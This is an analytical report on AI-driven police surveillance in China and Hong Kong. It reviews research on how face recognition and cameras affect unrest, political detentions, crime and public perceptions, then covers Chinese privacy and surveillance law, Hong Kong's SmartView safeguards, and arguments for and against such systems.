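*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) tested whether face recognition helps Chinese authorities contain unrest. It used 9,267 episodes from 2014 to 2020 from GDELT, a database that automatically extracts events from news reports. Only about a quarter of the episodes were protests. The rest included demands, such as calls for a policy change, and threats, such as threats of a boycott.

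To measure purchases, the economists searched nearly three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 and matched the winners with a list of 7,837 Chinese face recognition companies. They found 28,023 contracts with police and other security bodies, including one signed in Heilongjiang province in 2018 for a system covering at least 30 million people. The count probably misses many purchases because distributors often win the contracts for Hikvision's equipment. It may also include some contracts for other products from the listed companies.

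The economists compared prefectures, the level of government between province and county, quarter by quarter. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how widely values vary), or about 18 episodes, its purchases of face recognition rose by 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. The standard deviation for unrest is far above the average of 2.4 episodes because a few places have very many. Purchases had barely risen before the unrest, which suggests that police were reacting to it. The link was even stronger when the economists used only changes in unrest that the weather could explain.

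Weather also gave them a way to test whether face recognition reduces unrest. Simply comparing places with a lot of face recognition and places with little would be misleading, since police buy more of it where unrest is common. But a thunderstorm does not depend on what police bought last year, and it can affect whether people turn out. A statistical procedure chose from 18 weather measurements and their combinations, taking into account whether there was unrest elsewhere in China on the same day. The result was an index of how favourable conditions were to unrest in each prefecture. The economists then estimated

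unrest = *a* × AI + *b* × weather + *c* × (AI × weather) + other factors

Here "AI" is the stock of face recognition contracts police had built up by the previous quarter. The other factors include lasting differences between prefectures and nationwide changes. If *c* is negative, favourable weather sets off less unrest where police have bought more face recognition.

The estimates were 0.92 for *b* and −0.23 for *c*. When the weather index was one standard deviation above average, unrest rose by 0.92 standard deviations in a prefecture with an average stock of face recognition. In a prefecture with a stock one standard deviation larger, unrest rose by 0.69, a quarter less. After controls for the local economy, population and government revenue, the reduction is 28 per cent, but the data are compatible with a reduction of anywhere from about 2 to 54 per cent.

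Face recognition had a larger effect where police had also bought many high-resolution cameras. There, it reduced the influence of the weather by more than half. The cameras had no detectable effect by themselves.

Beraja and colleagues also found no comparable effect from AI purchases by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools. This counts against the idea that places that buy modern technology are calmer simply because they are better governed. Controlling for police hiring hardly changed the result.

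However, the study does not show how many protests face recognition prevented in total. In average weather, a larger stock of the technology was associated with only about 0.15 fewer episodes per quarter, and after controls the difference was too small to distinguish from zero. Police buy more where they expect trouble, which could hide part of a real reduction. Face recognition may also limit unrest in favourable conditions but change little the rest of the time.

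Prefectures also did not buy face recognition at random, and one that bought it may have sent more officers into the streets or settled grievances at the same time. GDELT's data on unrest come from news reports, which may be censored. However, the economists found similar results for protests, demands and threats, even though censors probably treat these differently. GDELT also cannot distinguish a protest that never began from one that police broke up before any reporter heard of it.

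Beraja and colleagues say they do not regard AI as the main source of China's political stability. Their results also do not concern forecasting. Face recognition may have helped police identify protesters or deterred people from protesting, and neither requires software that predicts where the next protest will be.

### What police contracts did for the companies

The same study found that in the two years after companies won their first police contract in a prefecture with recent unrest, they released about ten more software products than they would otherwise have, an increase of 49 per cent. Some of the additional products were for commercial customers such as shops. The companies also became three times as likely to start exporting. Before the contracts, their output had not been growing unusually fast.

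Police contracts had a larger effect than other government contracts in the same places, so government money alone does not explain the increase. Beraja and colleagues suggest that access to police data helps, because a company can use what it learns from a large collection of faces in other products. This fits iFlytek's interest in police reports as a source of data.

A count of registered products is a poor measure of their quality, though, and the program that sorted them by type of customer was correct only 72 per cent of the time. The relationship may also be weaker for the current upgrade, because police are now buying language models, such as DeepSeek's, that companies developed mainly for other customers, and Hikvision's public service division accounts for only about an eighth of the company's sales.

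### More cameras and more political detentions

Surveillance may reduce protest partly by helping police detain the people who would organise it. In *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, Xu (2020) argues that a government that cannot tell determined opponents from mildly dissatisfied people has to keep many citizens fairly content, for example through welfare. In this theory, surveillance helps the government identify and detain its determined opponents, so it can spend less on everyone else.

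Xu studied the Golden Shield, a national police programme that linked population databases, identity checks at hotels and stations, and internet monitoring. About 40 prefectures had finished the first phase by 2005, before the other 280. After 2005, counties in the early prefectures spent between 3.6 and 11.6 per cent more on public security than the others, depending on which of two statistical methods is used. The methods make different assumptions about why counties differ, and the true effect probably lies between their results. Some of the increase may have been the cost of running the new systems.

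A later phase added street cameras in about 660 pilot counties and urban districts, in three waves between 2008 and 2012. Xu compared 4,531 political detentions from 2006 to 2017. Pilot areas had about 0.1 more detentions per area each year than other areas. The average was 0.13, so the number nearly doubled. Such detentions are rare in any one county, so the increase amounts to only about 66 more a year across all the pilot areas.

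The result held when Xu left out Beijing, Tibet and Xinjiang, where political arrests are most common. Pilot areas and other areas had followed similar trends beforehand, and past political arrests did not predict which places became pilots. But the data include only detentions that became known outside the police. If activists in the pilot areas were better at publicising arrests, the effect would look larger than it was.

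By 2017 the difference between the two groups had disappeared. Xu suggests that police may already have arrested most of the active dissidents, or that people had learned to hide from surveillance. The data cannot show which is right. This matters because, if people hid, police may have found fewer opponents to arrest even though the number of opponents had not fallen.

Welfare provision, investment in agriculture and other public goods declined in places with the Golden Shield, as the theory predicts. Even people who never protest may lose services, because the local government no longer needs to win as much goodwill.

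### Crime in cities with more cameras

*Keeping an eye on the villain* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that crime fell faster between 2014 and 2019 in Chinese cities with denser camera networks. A simple comparison between cities cannot show that cameras caused a fall in crime. *Surveillance cameras and crime* (Alexandrie, 2017) warns that authorities may install cameras where crime is already rising, so a city can have many cameras and a lot of crime even if the cameras work. *Surveillance state* (South China Morning Post, 2020) reported that cities with more cameras had hardly any less crime, but it only compared camera numbers with a crowdsourced crime index.

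Ma and colleagues dealt with this problem by looking at where camera manufacturers were already located. A city with a local manufacturer would probably install more cameras whether or not crime was rising. They found that crime fell more in these cities, especially crime that happens in public view, as one would expect if the cameras caused the drop. The method fails if manufacturers affect crime in some other way. Hangzhou, for example, has Hikvision but also many well-paid technology jobs, which might reduce theft without any cameras.

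Crime may also have moved. A thief who goes to an unwatched street in the same city still adds to that city's total, so a citywide fall suggests that crime did more than move within the city. But if thieves moved to a city with fewer cameras, crime would fall in one city and rise in the other, and comparing the two would overstate the number of crimes prevented. Offenders can also move online, where street cameras are little help. China Daily reported in January 2025 that telephone and online fraud had risen continuously in recent years.

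Alexandrie's review of seven experimental studies of cameras outside China found crime reductions of 24 to 28 per cent in some settings and none in others.

Ma and colleagues estimate that preventing one crime cost about $6,373 and call this highly cost-effective. A draft from two years earlier (Feng, Ma and colleagues, 2024) put the cost at $5,922. Whether either amount is worth spending depends on the crime, since it is much more than the owner of a stolen bicycle loses but can be far less than a serious assault costs the victim.

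At the exchange rate of early 2025, $6,373 is about Rmb46,000, so Yaodu's Rmb900,000 camera project would have to prevent about 20 crimes to be equally cost-effective. If the new cameras replace old ones, they would have to prevent about 20 more crimes than the old cameras would have.

### Official success figures

Officials credit AI with much larger effects. Ji Jing's article *AI-empowered safety* (2026), in the state magazine Beijing Review, calls AI a main driver of growing safety in China and reports that criminal cases fell by 12.8 per cent in 2025. China Daily describes a team of 35 "AI police" in Kunshan, near Shanghai, who use data analysis to investigate fraud. In one case, they took ten minutes to trace a victim's money and intercept a delivery of Rmb500,000. Police in Hefei, in Anhui province, use software that makes automatic warning calls.

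Single arrests also make good publicity. In an earlier case, face recognition was said to have picked out a man wanted for "economic crimes" among 60,000 people at a pop concert. *Global AI Ethics* (2019) cites this case as an example of official exaggeration.

| Claim | Comparison it lacks |
|---|---|
| Criminal cases fell by 12.8 per cent in 2025 | Similar places where police did not adopt AI |
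| Kunshan's team helped solve 609 fraud cases and recover Rmb32.47 million | What the same officers would have achieved with ordinary methods |
| The team's efficiency rose more than fivefold | Earlier cases of similar difficulty, with a definition of efficiency |
| Hefei kept nearly 3 million people from becoming fraud victims in 2024 | Fraud among similar people who received no warning |
| Face recognition found a wanted man at a concert | Wanted people it missed and innocent people it flagged |
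| Hikvision's text search replaces 45 minutes of video review with ten seconds | Total time per case, including checks and false leads |

Some of the fall in criminal cases may have other causes. Cases were already less common in 2023 than in 2019, before the current campaign began. Chinese police say they have captured 53,000 suspects since July 2023 in a crackdown on fraud gangs in northern Myanmar, which may have contributed to the decline. Changes in how police record cases may have contributed too.

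Hefei's figure of 3 million is implausible if it counts only people who would otherwise have lost money to fraud, because that would be nearly a third of the city's roughly 10 million residents in a single year. The 3 million are more likely people whom police warned. If, for example, 5 in 1,000 of them would have fallen for a fraud without a warning and 2 in 1,000 did so after one, the warnings would have prevented 9,000 frauds, which would still be a considerable success.

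Police could measure the effect of a new kind of fraud warning by giving it to a random half of the people at risk and comparing losses in the two halves. Fraud suits such a test because victims usually find out that they have lost money.

Claims that the technology saves labour have somewhat better support. Beraja and colleagues found that police departments hired fewer people after buying face recognition, and that a larger share of the recruits had desk jobs. This fits the idea that software replaces some patrols and creates more work for analysts. Sha and colleagues conclude from their survey that AI has made police better at maintaining social control, but their evidence is officers' own accounts.

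### Whether people feel safer

People in cities with more cameras say they feel somewhat safer. In *The heterogeneous impact of public security cameras on safety perceptions in cities*, Liang, Liu and colleagues combined 22,572 camera contracts from 2013 to 2017 with surveys of more than 11,000 people in 2016 and 2018. They report that a 10 per cent increase in camera spending per person raises perceived safety by 0.2 units, a third of a standard deviation.

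The study's own estimates imply a much smaller effect, which is statistically detectable but which residents would hardly notice. The coefficient on the natural logarithm of spending is 0.020, so a 10 per cent increase in spending would raise perceived safety by about 0.002 units, and doubling spending would raise it by about 0.014 units.

Cameras made local residents feel safer, but they did so for migrants from other parts of China only if the migrants had friends or neighbours they could rely on. Liang and colleagues found a benefit in cities where people trusted the local authorities and almost none where they did not. People who expect the police to check their residence papers may see a camera as a threat rather than as protection.

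Other surveys have found fairly high public support for surveillance in China. Liang and colleagues attribute this to trust in the government and a belief that cameras prevent crime. Many people may sincerely hold these views, given how rare violent crime is. But Xu points out that citizens of dictatorships have reason to hide opposition when they fear repression, and the same fear can affect survey answers.

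Ma and colleagues found that people in cities with more cameras were more satisfied with the government, but this result is hard to interpret. Residents may have been grateful for safer streets, or they may have been more careful about criticising the government to a stranger, in which case surveillance could raise measured approval without changing anyone's opinion.

Researchers can give people some protection with a list experiment. Half the respondents see three harmless statements, and the other half see the same three plus "I oppose the cameras on my street". Everyone reports only how many statements they agree with. If the averages are 1.4 and 1.7, about 30 per cent agree with the fourth statement, but no individual has revealed whether they do. Even then, someone who thinks the interviewer works for the police may refuse to take part.

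Self-censorship is even harder to measure because it consists of what people decided not to say. Arrest records cannot show it, and surveys rely on people admitting to opinions they usually hide.

Surveillance may also change non-political behaviour. Chen, in *Does State Surveillance Benefit a Firm's Internal Control?*, found that companies had better internal controls and more reliable reporting after their cities installed security cameras. Feng and colleagues found that people, especially women, worked longer hours under surveillance, and linked this to feeling safer. The result for companies is surprising because street cameras do not monitor a firm's accounts. Managers may be more careful when they feel watched, but cities that installed cameras early may have tightened business inspections at the same time.

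### Deterrence without accuracy

Alison Sile Chen-Zhao, a researcher at the University of California San Diego who studies AI and surveillance, told Vivian Wang that surveillance "doesn't need to achieve a very high accuracy" to change behaviour. People who believe the state is watching will think twice before doing anything it might disapprove of.

If she is right, the police benefit when the technology's abilities are exaggerated. *Global AI Ethics* cites New York Times reporting that billboards showing jaywalkers in Chinese cities relied on people sorting through photographs rather than on face recognition. Pedestrians who believed the billboards were automatic still had a reason to wait for the green light. Robots may deter people in the same way. Ji Jing reports that police in Wuxi plan to have robots patrol residential areas on their own, and a police ministry researcher at the conference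 Wang attended suggested training patrol robots to spot protest banners. Such robots could discourage people from carrying banners even if they missed most of them.

There is good evidence that cameras deter ordinary crime. In *The Deterrent Effect of Surveillance Cameras on Crime*, Gomez, Mejia and Tobon (2021) studied a programme in Medellín, Colombia, that placed cameras almost at random. Crime fell near the cameras even though the police had no extra capacity to monitor them and prosecutors could not use the footage. Arrests fell too, so the cameras cannot have worked by helping police lock up more offenders. The researchers found no sign that crime had moved elsewhere.

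The Chinese results on unrest fit the argument less well. If the mere sight of a camera deterred protest, prefectures with more cameras should have had less unrest even without much face recognition, but Beraja and colleagues found no such effect. Protesters often show their faces in public deliberately, so a camera may frighten them only if they believe police can use it to identify them. Even that belief does not always deter people. In November 2022, people protested in cities full of cameras, and some covered their faces.

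Too many mistakes can weaken deterrence as well. What discourages someone from protesting is the additional risk:

added risk = chance of punishment for protesting − chance of punishment for staying at home

When police carelessly detain people who stay at home, they punish more people overall but give them less reason to obey. If people expect police to detain 30 per cent of protesters and 1 per cent of those who stay at home, protesting raises their risk of detention by 29 percentage points. If police detain 20 per cent of those who stay at home, protesting raises the risk by only 10 points. People may also start avoiding harmless things that could attract attention, such as going to a shopping centre or installing a foreign messaging app, as happened in Xinjiang.

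The argument fails for attackers who do not care about being caught. A man who drives into a crowd in daylight may already expect the police to arrest or kill him, so a camera can do little more to deter him. The attacks of 2024 took place in a country with hundreds of millions of cameras, and they might have happened even if most people had believed those cameras were perfect.

To stop an attacker whom cameras don't deter, police have to identify the danger accurately and reach the scene in time. An unreliable system may therefore discourage a thief or a cautious protester but do almost nothing to prevent the violence that gave the upgrade much of its urgency.

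### What nobody has measured about the upgrade

No independent evaluation of the 2026 upgrades appears to have been published. Rinaldi and Mei examine how Chinese security bodies understand AI and what its adoption might lead to, but they do not measure its effects. Much of the equipment is also too new to judge. Minhang's police, for example, were not due to accept their system before the last days of 2026.

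The older studies are a limited guide to the upgrade's effects. Face recognition mainly threatens people whose faces police can match to a name, while text search can find someone they can't identify by searching for a coat or a placard. That could deter more people, or it could make little difference because most of them already assumed the cameras could do this. Behaviour alerts might bring police to a fight sooner, but false alarms might also take officers away from real emergencies.

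Districts are buying the equipment at different times, so researchers could compare places before and after it arrives, as Xu did with the camera pilots. They would need records of what happened after each alert and the date officers began using each system, which is not in the tenders. A useful study would count the innocent people police stopped as well as the offenders they caught. Police have most of this information but little reason to publish it.

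The upgrade's effect on protest will be harder to study than the older network's, because the 2026 online censorship campaign has probably already lowered public counts of unrest. A researcher who only compared protest reports from before and after the upgrade could easily attribute to the cameras a drop caused by censorship.

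## What the law allows and how the system is defended and criticised

Chinese law sets fairly strict limits on who may put up a camera in public and what a business may do with people's faces, but it limits the police much less. The main national rules are a privacy law from 2021 and two sets of regulations from 2025, one on video systems and one on face recognition. None of them mentions predictive policing, text search or behaviour alerts.

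### The privacy law of 2021

The Personal Information Protection Law binds companies and state bodies, including the police. Article 26 allows cameras and identification equipment in public places only where public security requires them, and only with clear signs (Creemers and Webster, 2021, *Personal Information Protection Law of the People's Republic of China*). It also bars anyone from using the images for another purpose without the separate consent of the people shown, so a shopping centre can't use its security footage for advertising unless they agree. The article hardly restricts the police, because almost everything they do serves public security and the law doesn't define the term.

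Police also don't need consent for anything their statutory duties require. Article 34 limits state bodies to what is necessary for their duties and to the powers and procedures set out in other laws. Article 35 requires them to notify the people whose data they use, except where other laws demand secrecy or where notice would hinder their work. The law requires notice after an emergency that made earlier notice impossible, but it sets no deadline for police to tell an innocent person about a mistaken investigation.

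A company that seriously breaks the law risks a fine of up to Rmb50 million or 5 per cent of its annual revenue. For state bodies, Article 68 provides for an order to correct the problem and disciplinary action against the staff responsible.

### The 2025 regulations on video systems

In February 2025 the State Council published new rules on public cameras, the *Regulations on the Management of the Public Security Video Imaging Information System* (2025), and presented them as better protection for personal privacy. They took effect that April. Local governments may install cameras on main roads, bridges and squares, and operators may install them in places such as stations, schools and shopping centres. The regulations ban cameras in hotel rooms, dormitory rooms, toilets and changing rooms. An organisation that breaks this ban faces a fine of at most Rmb20,000, about the price of four of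 Yaodu's AI cameras.

Operators must keep footage for at least 30 days and then delete it once it has served its purpose, unless another law sets a different period. They must record who viewed it and why. Article 20 lets state bodies retrieve footage for investigations and emergencies, within the powers and procedures set by other laws. The regulations themselves do not require approval from a judge or from an officer of a particular rank.

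The regulations define a video system as one that collects, transmits, displays and stores images. The definition does not include analysis, and no article deals with AI. The general ban on misusing footage still applies, but if a police bureau adds text search to 3,000 existing cameras, the regulations contain no specific rules on what its officers may search for.

The police also supervise the system they use. The Ministry of Public Security oversees public cameras nationally, and local bureaus inspect them. If officers break the rules, a higher police authority or another responsible department orders a correction. Anyone may report abuse, but the regulations create no independent body to investigate it.

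Operators must tell the county police where their cameras are, how many they have and what type they are. In a public notice, the Beijing Municipal Public Security Bureau gave operators of existing systems until 1 July 2025 to register and let sensitive organisations file on paper instead of online. Registration helps police find illegal cameras, but it also shows them where other people's cameras are. If the ministry published the totals, outsiders could count China's public cameras more reliably than they can from shipment data.

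### The 2025 measures on face recognition

The internet regulator and the Ministry of Public Security jointly issued separate rules on face recognition, which took effect in June 2025. China Daily's *Facial recognition concerns addressed* (2025) acknowledged that growing use of the technology had raised privacy concerns. CSET's *Measures for the Security Management of Facial Recognition Technology Applications* (2025), an English translation, shows that the rules bind any organisation or individual that decides how to use facial data and do not exempt the police by name.

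Users of face recognition must have a specific purpose and assess the risks to people in advance. In public places, its use must be necessary for public security and marked with clear signs. An organisation that stores the faces of 100,000 people must register with the provincial internet regulator. A business may not make face recognition the only way to prove identity if other methods would work as well.

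The most awkward rule for police is Article 8, which requires facial data to stay inside the recognition device and bars sending it over the internet. Police could not run a citywide search if every face stayed in its camera. But the article allows exceptions where another law or administrative regulation provides for them. It may also not apply to police video networks, which often use lines separate from the internet, as in Dongxing, though the measures do not make this clear.

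They also exempt research and the training of algorithms. A company improving its face recognition can therefore use facial data under looser conditions than a gym checking its members at the door, though the privacy law still covers both.

### What changed in 2026

A national standard for police video analysis, the Standardization Administration of China's *Video and image analysis system for public security* (2025), took effect on 1 May 2026. Of the new rules, it relates most closely to the current upgrade, but it sets technical requirements, not limits on police powers. The GB/T prefix in its number marks it as a recommended standard, and the video regulations oblige suppliers to meet only mandatory ones. A police bureau can still make it binding by writing it into a tender.

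The revised law on minor offences, in force since January 2026, offers more protection. Article 6 of *Penalties for Violations of Public Security Administration* (2025) requires police to base penalties on facts and keep them proportionate. An officer who fined someone only because of a high risk score from software would have trouble meeting that standard. However, the article covers only penalties, and much of what happens to a flagged person, such as questioning or a monthly visit, is not legally a penalty.

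### What a wrongly flagged person can do

Suppose again that software wrongly matches a stranger on a station camera to the teacher Li. If Li uses that station, she has seen the sign under the camera. But nobody has to tell her about the match if telling her would hinder police work, so she may learn of it only when an officer asks why she was at the station.

She can then request a copy of her data under Article 45 of the privacy law, but the exceptions for secrecy and police work apply again. Under the video regulations, she can ask to see the station's footage if she needs it to protect her life, health or property, but the station must agree. The footage might clear her immediately. But if the officer comes six weeks after the match, the station may already have deleted the footage, even though the match remains in the police database.

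Article 46 gives people the right to have incorrect data about them corrected, and it contains no exception for police secrecy. But they have to discover the error first, and the article doesn't expressly require the police to find every office that received a copy.

Another provision, Article 24, lets people demand an explanation of an automated decision that seriously affects them, and refuse decisions made solely by software. It seems to fit her case, but police can answer that the software only suggested her name and an officer decided to visit. This would be true even if the officer never questioned the match.

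If the police reject her request, they have to give a reason, and she can sue. She can also claim compensation for harm, and the body that handled her data then has to prove it was not at fault. This helps her because she could hardly prove how secret software made its mistake. If police fined or briefly detained her for a minor offence, she could also challenge that decision in court. But courts do not hear administrative suits over steps that police take under criminal procedure law, and the party commission that oversees the police also oversees the courts.

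Li therefore has more rights on paper than one might expect, but she cannot use most of them without information that the police control. Police had released Alim as innocent, but he later set off an alarm in Xinjiang and received advice instead of a correction.

### Hong Kong's SmartView network

Hong Kong has its own legal system, and its police have described their safeguards in more detail. The city launched its SmartView camera network in 2024 and switched on face recognition on 16 November 2026. Police have more than 10,000 cameras and plan to have about 60,000 by 2028, according to The Standard's *Police to add AI facial recognition to Smart View CCTV system* (2026). CNA's *Hong Kong rolls out AI facial recognition across CCTV network* (2026) reports that the AI functions also monitor crowds and read number plates.

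Most of the information about safeguards comes from police statements. Zhao (2026) lists the storage limits and the promise of human review in *Hong Kong's AI-powered surveillance camera network also safeguards national security*, an article in the state newspaper Global Times. The volunteer-run site anoni.net compares local press reports in *Facial recognition and mall cameras in Hong Kong's SmartView programme* (2026).

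| | What Hong Kong police promise | What mainland national rules require |
|---|---|---|
| Video | Deletion within 31 days, with an exception for the public interest | Storage for at least 30 days, then deletion once it has served its purpose |
| Face data | Deletion within 180 days | The shortest period the purpose needs, unless another law differs |
| Approval | An inspector or higher officer approves each use | Powers and procedures in other laws |
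| Human review | Officers assess each result and use other methods before acting | No general duty to check a match |
| Records | Police log and review all use | Operators record who viewed footage and why |

A fixed limit of six months is clearer than "the shortest period", so a citizen or court could more easily tell whether police had broken it. Human review is harder to assess. A check counts as human review whether the officer has 30 seconds or an hour per match, and the police have not published an error rate for either. The inspector who approves a search also belongs to the force requesting it.

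It is unclear whose face data the police keep for 180 days. If they keep only data on people they have already searched for, they will hold little of it. But police told reporters that longer storage would help with crimes committed six months or a year earlier, which makes most sense if the system also stores the faces of people who were not suspects at the time. They also said, correctly, that facial features take up little space. If each of 10,000 cameras recorded 3,000 faces a day at 1 kilobyte each, 180 days of data would fill 5.4 terabytes, which fits on one large hard disk. That would be about 720 sightings for every resident.

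Police are preparing to add cameras in shopping centres and say that Hong Kong's privacy commissioner sees no legal problem. As of 8 November, anoni.net could find no public statement by the commissioner on the plan. In general guidance from 2025, the commissioner warned that people do not usually expect cameras to recognise and track them, so operators need a strong justification. The police encourage but do not require the centres to put up SmartView signs.

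### The case for the system

The best argument for these tools is that they can find people who need help. During a trial in October 2026, Hong Kong police found a missing care-home resident in their eighties within 90 minutes of the report. One success doesn't show how often such searches fail, but the benefit is easy to understand, especially for people with dementia. In such cases, the family supplies a photograph and agrees to the search. These cases support a power to look for a particular person for a few hours more strongly than they support keeping records of everyone's face for six months.

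Police also credit SmartView with helping to solve 2,192 criminal cases by the end of October 2026. These cases predate the general launch of face recognition, so they are at most evidence that the cameras themselves help solve crimes.

Olcott writes that surveillance networks on the mainland have improved road safety and the response to fires and floods, but gives no figures. A camera that detects smoke or a blocked road can save time. Ji Jing writes that robots can also enter dangerous places before officers do. Critics can accept all of this and still object to personal profiles, because a flood warning doesn't require anyone's name. Sharing cameras saves a city money, and the city can share them without giving every office access to identities.

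Hikvision told the Financial Times that its products "record the objective, real world" and digitalise routine tasks that used to need manual review. The point about routine tasks is fair, since nobody benefits from an officer spending hours watching an empty street. But the claim of objectivity describes a camera better than it describes AI. Software that labels a scene "abnormal" applies someone's idea of what is normal, so it can raise a false alarm even when the recording itself is objective.

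The public also wants order, and the support for cameras found in surveys probably does not come only from fear. But people who want fewer stabbings have not necessarily agreed to the monitoring of petitioners. They also cannot judge the danger properly when the authorities hide it. HRIC notes that censors suppressed coverage of a knife attack that killed several people in Shenyang in April 2026, and that officials issued no statement.

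### The case against it

Maya Wang of Human Rights Watch told the Financial Times that the philosophy behind Chinese surveillance "is becoming more comprehensive". Her concern is scale: when officers had to watch the video themselves, their working hours limited how many people they could follow, and AI weakens that limit. For now, the 12 tenders are modest and do not amount to monitoring everyone, and many of the products may work badly. That offers little reassurance if the software becomes cheaper and better while the law still sets no limit on what police may search for.

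The UN human rights office concluded in 2022 that China had committed serious human rights violations in Xinjiang and that its detentions there might amount to crimes against humanity. The Chinese government rejected the assessment as disinformation. In 2026 the UN special rapporteur on freedom of assembly, an independent expert who does not speak for that office, described China as an extreme case of ubiquitous surveillance. According to HRIC's summary, the rapporteur wants reviewers to assess a state's surveillance as a whole. That approach fits the Chinese system because police there combine camera footage, train tickets and phone records that may each look harmless alone.

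The rapporteur also recommends precaution, meaning that governments should take uncertain harms seriously before it is too late to prevent them. Chinese police justify early intervention in much the same way, but the two differ on which mistake is worse. If police wait, they may miss an attacker, but acting on weak evidence may harm many people who would never have attacked anyone and who have few ways to object.

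Chinese legal scholars work within narrower limits. The Ministry of Justice funded the research for Chen Yongsheng's article, which appeared in the journal of the official China Law Society. Chen accepts that big data has greatly improved the police's ability to solve and prevent crimes, but warns that police data may be wrong, incomplete or out of date. He proposes rules for collecting and processing this data, audits of the algorithms, and limits on where police may set up predictive systems and how they may use them.

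His proposals would help Li. A rule that every entry must include its source and date would make the false match easier to trace, and an audit could show how often the station camera makes such mistakes. Police may object that publishing their methods would help criminals, but an auditor could check the system in confidence and publish only its error rates. The privacy law already requires risk assessments for sensitive data and automated decisions, but the body that uses the data carries them out itself and doesn't have to publish them.

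Better accuracy would not satisfy the human rights critics. HRIC reports that Chinese police arrested 97 Tibetans in 2025 under the Cybersecurity Law for livestreaming and posting videos in Tibetan. A system that identified every one of them correctly would have made this worse. Chen's audits deal with mistaken police flags, but Wang and the UN experts also worry about people whom police correctly flag for acts that should not be crimes.

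### Limits in Europe and other democracies

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned the use of AI to assess, solely from a person's profile or personality traits, the risk that they will commit a crime. The Guizhou design, which would feed "personality traits" and "long-term emotional states" to a language model, would probably break this rule if police used it to predict crimes. But police may still use AI to support a human assessment that already rests on verifiable facts linked to a crime. The ban also doesn't cover maps of where burglaries are likely, and the act exempts systems used only for national security.

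The act allows police to use live face recognition in public for only a few purposes, such as finding missing people, preventing an imminent attack or locating suspects in serious crimes. A court or an independent authority has to authorise each use, normally in advance, whereas in Hong Kong a police inspector gives the authorisation.

Democracies also use these tools, sometimes badly, as Chicago's list and the French trial showed. Crow's Nest's *Hong Kong Police will add AI facial…* (November 2026), a digest of surveillance news, listed plans for live face recognition in the English city of Bath and charges against three officers accused of misusing number plate readers. It also reported that at least ten American local governments had moved to curb or drop Flock Safety cameras, and that the elected board of Milford, Connecticut, had voted unanimously to require approval before the city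 expands surveillance.

Courts can also intervene. In 2020 a British appeal court ruled that police in South Wales had used live face recognition unlawfully, partly because officers had too much discretion over whom to put on the watchlist and where to use the cameras. Ed Bridges, who brought the case, had walked past the cameras and did not have to show that the software had mistaken him for someone else.
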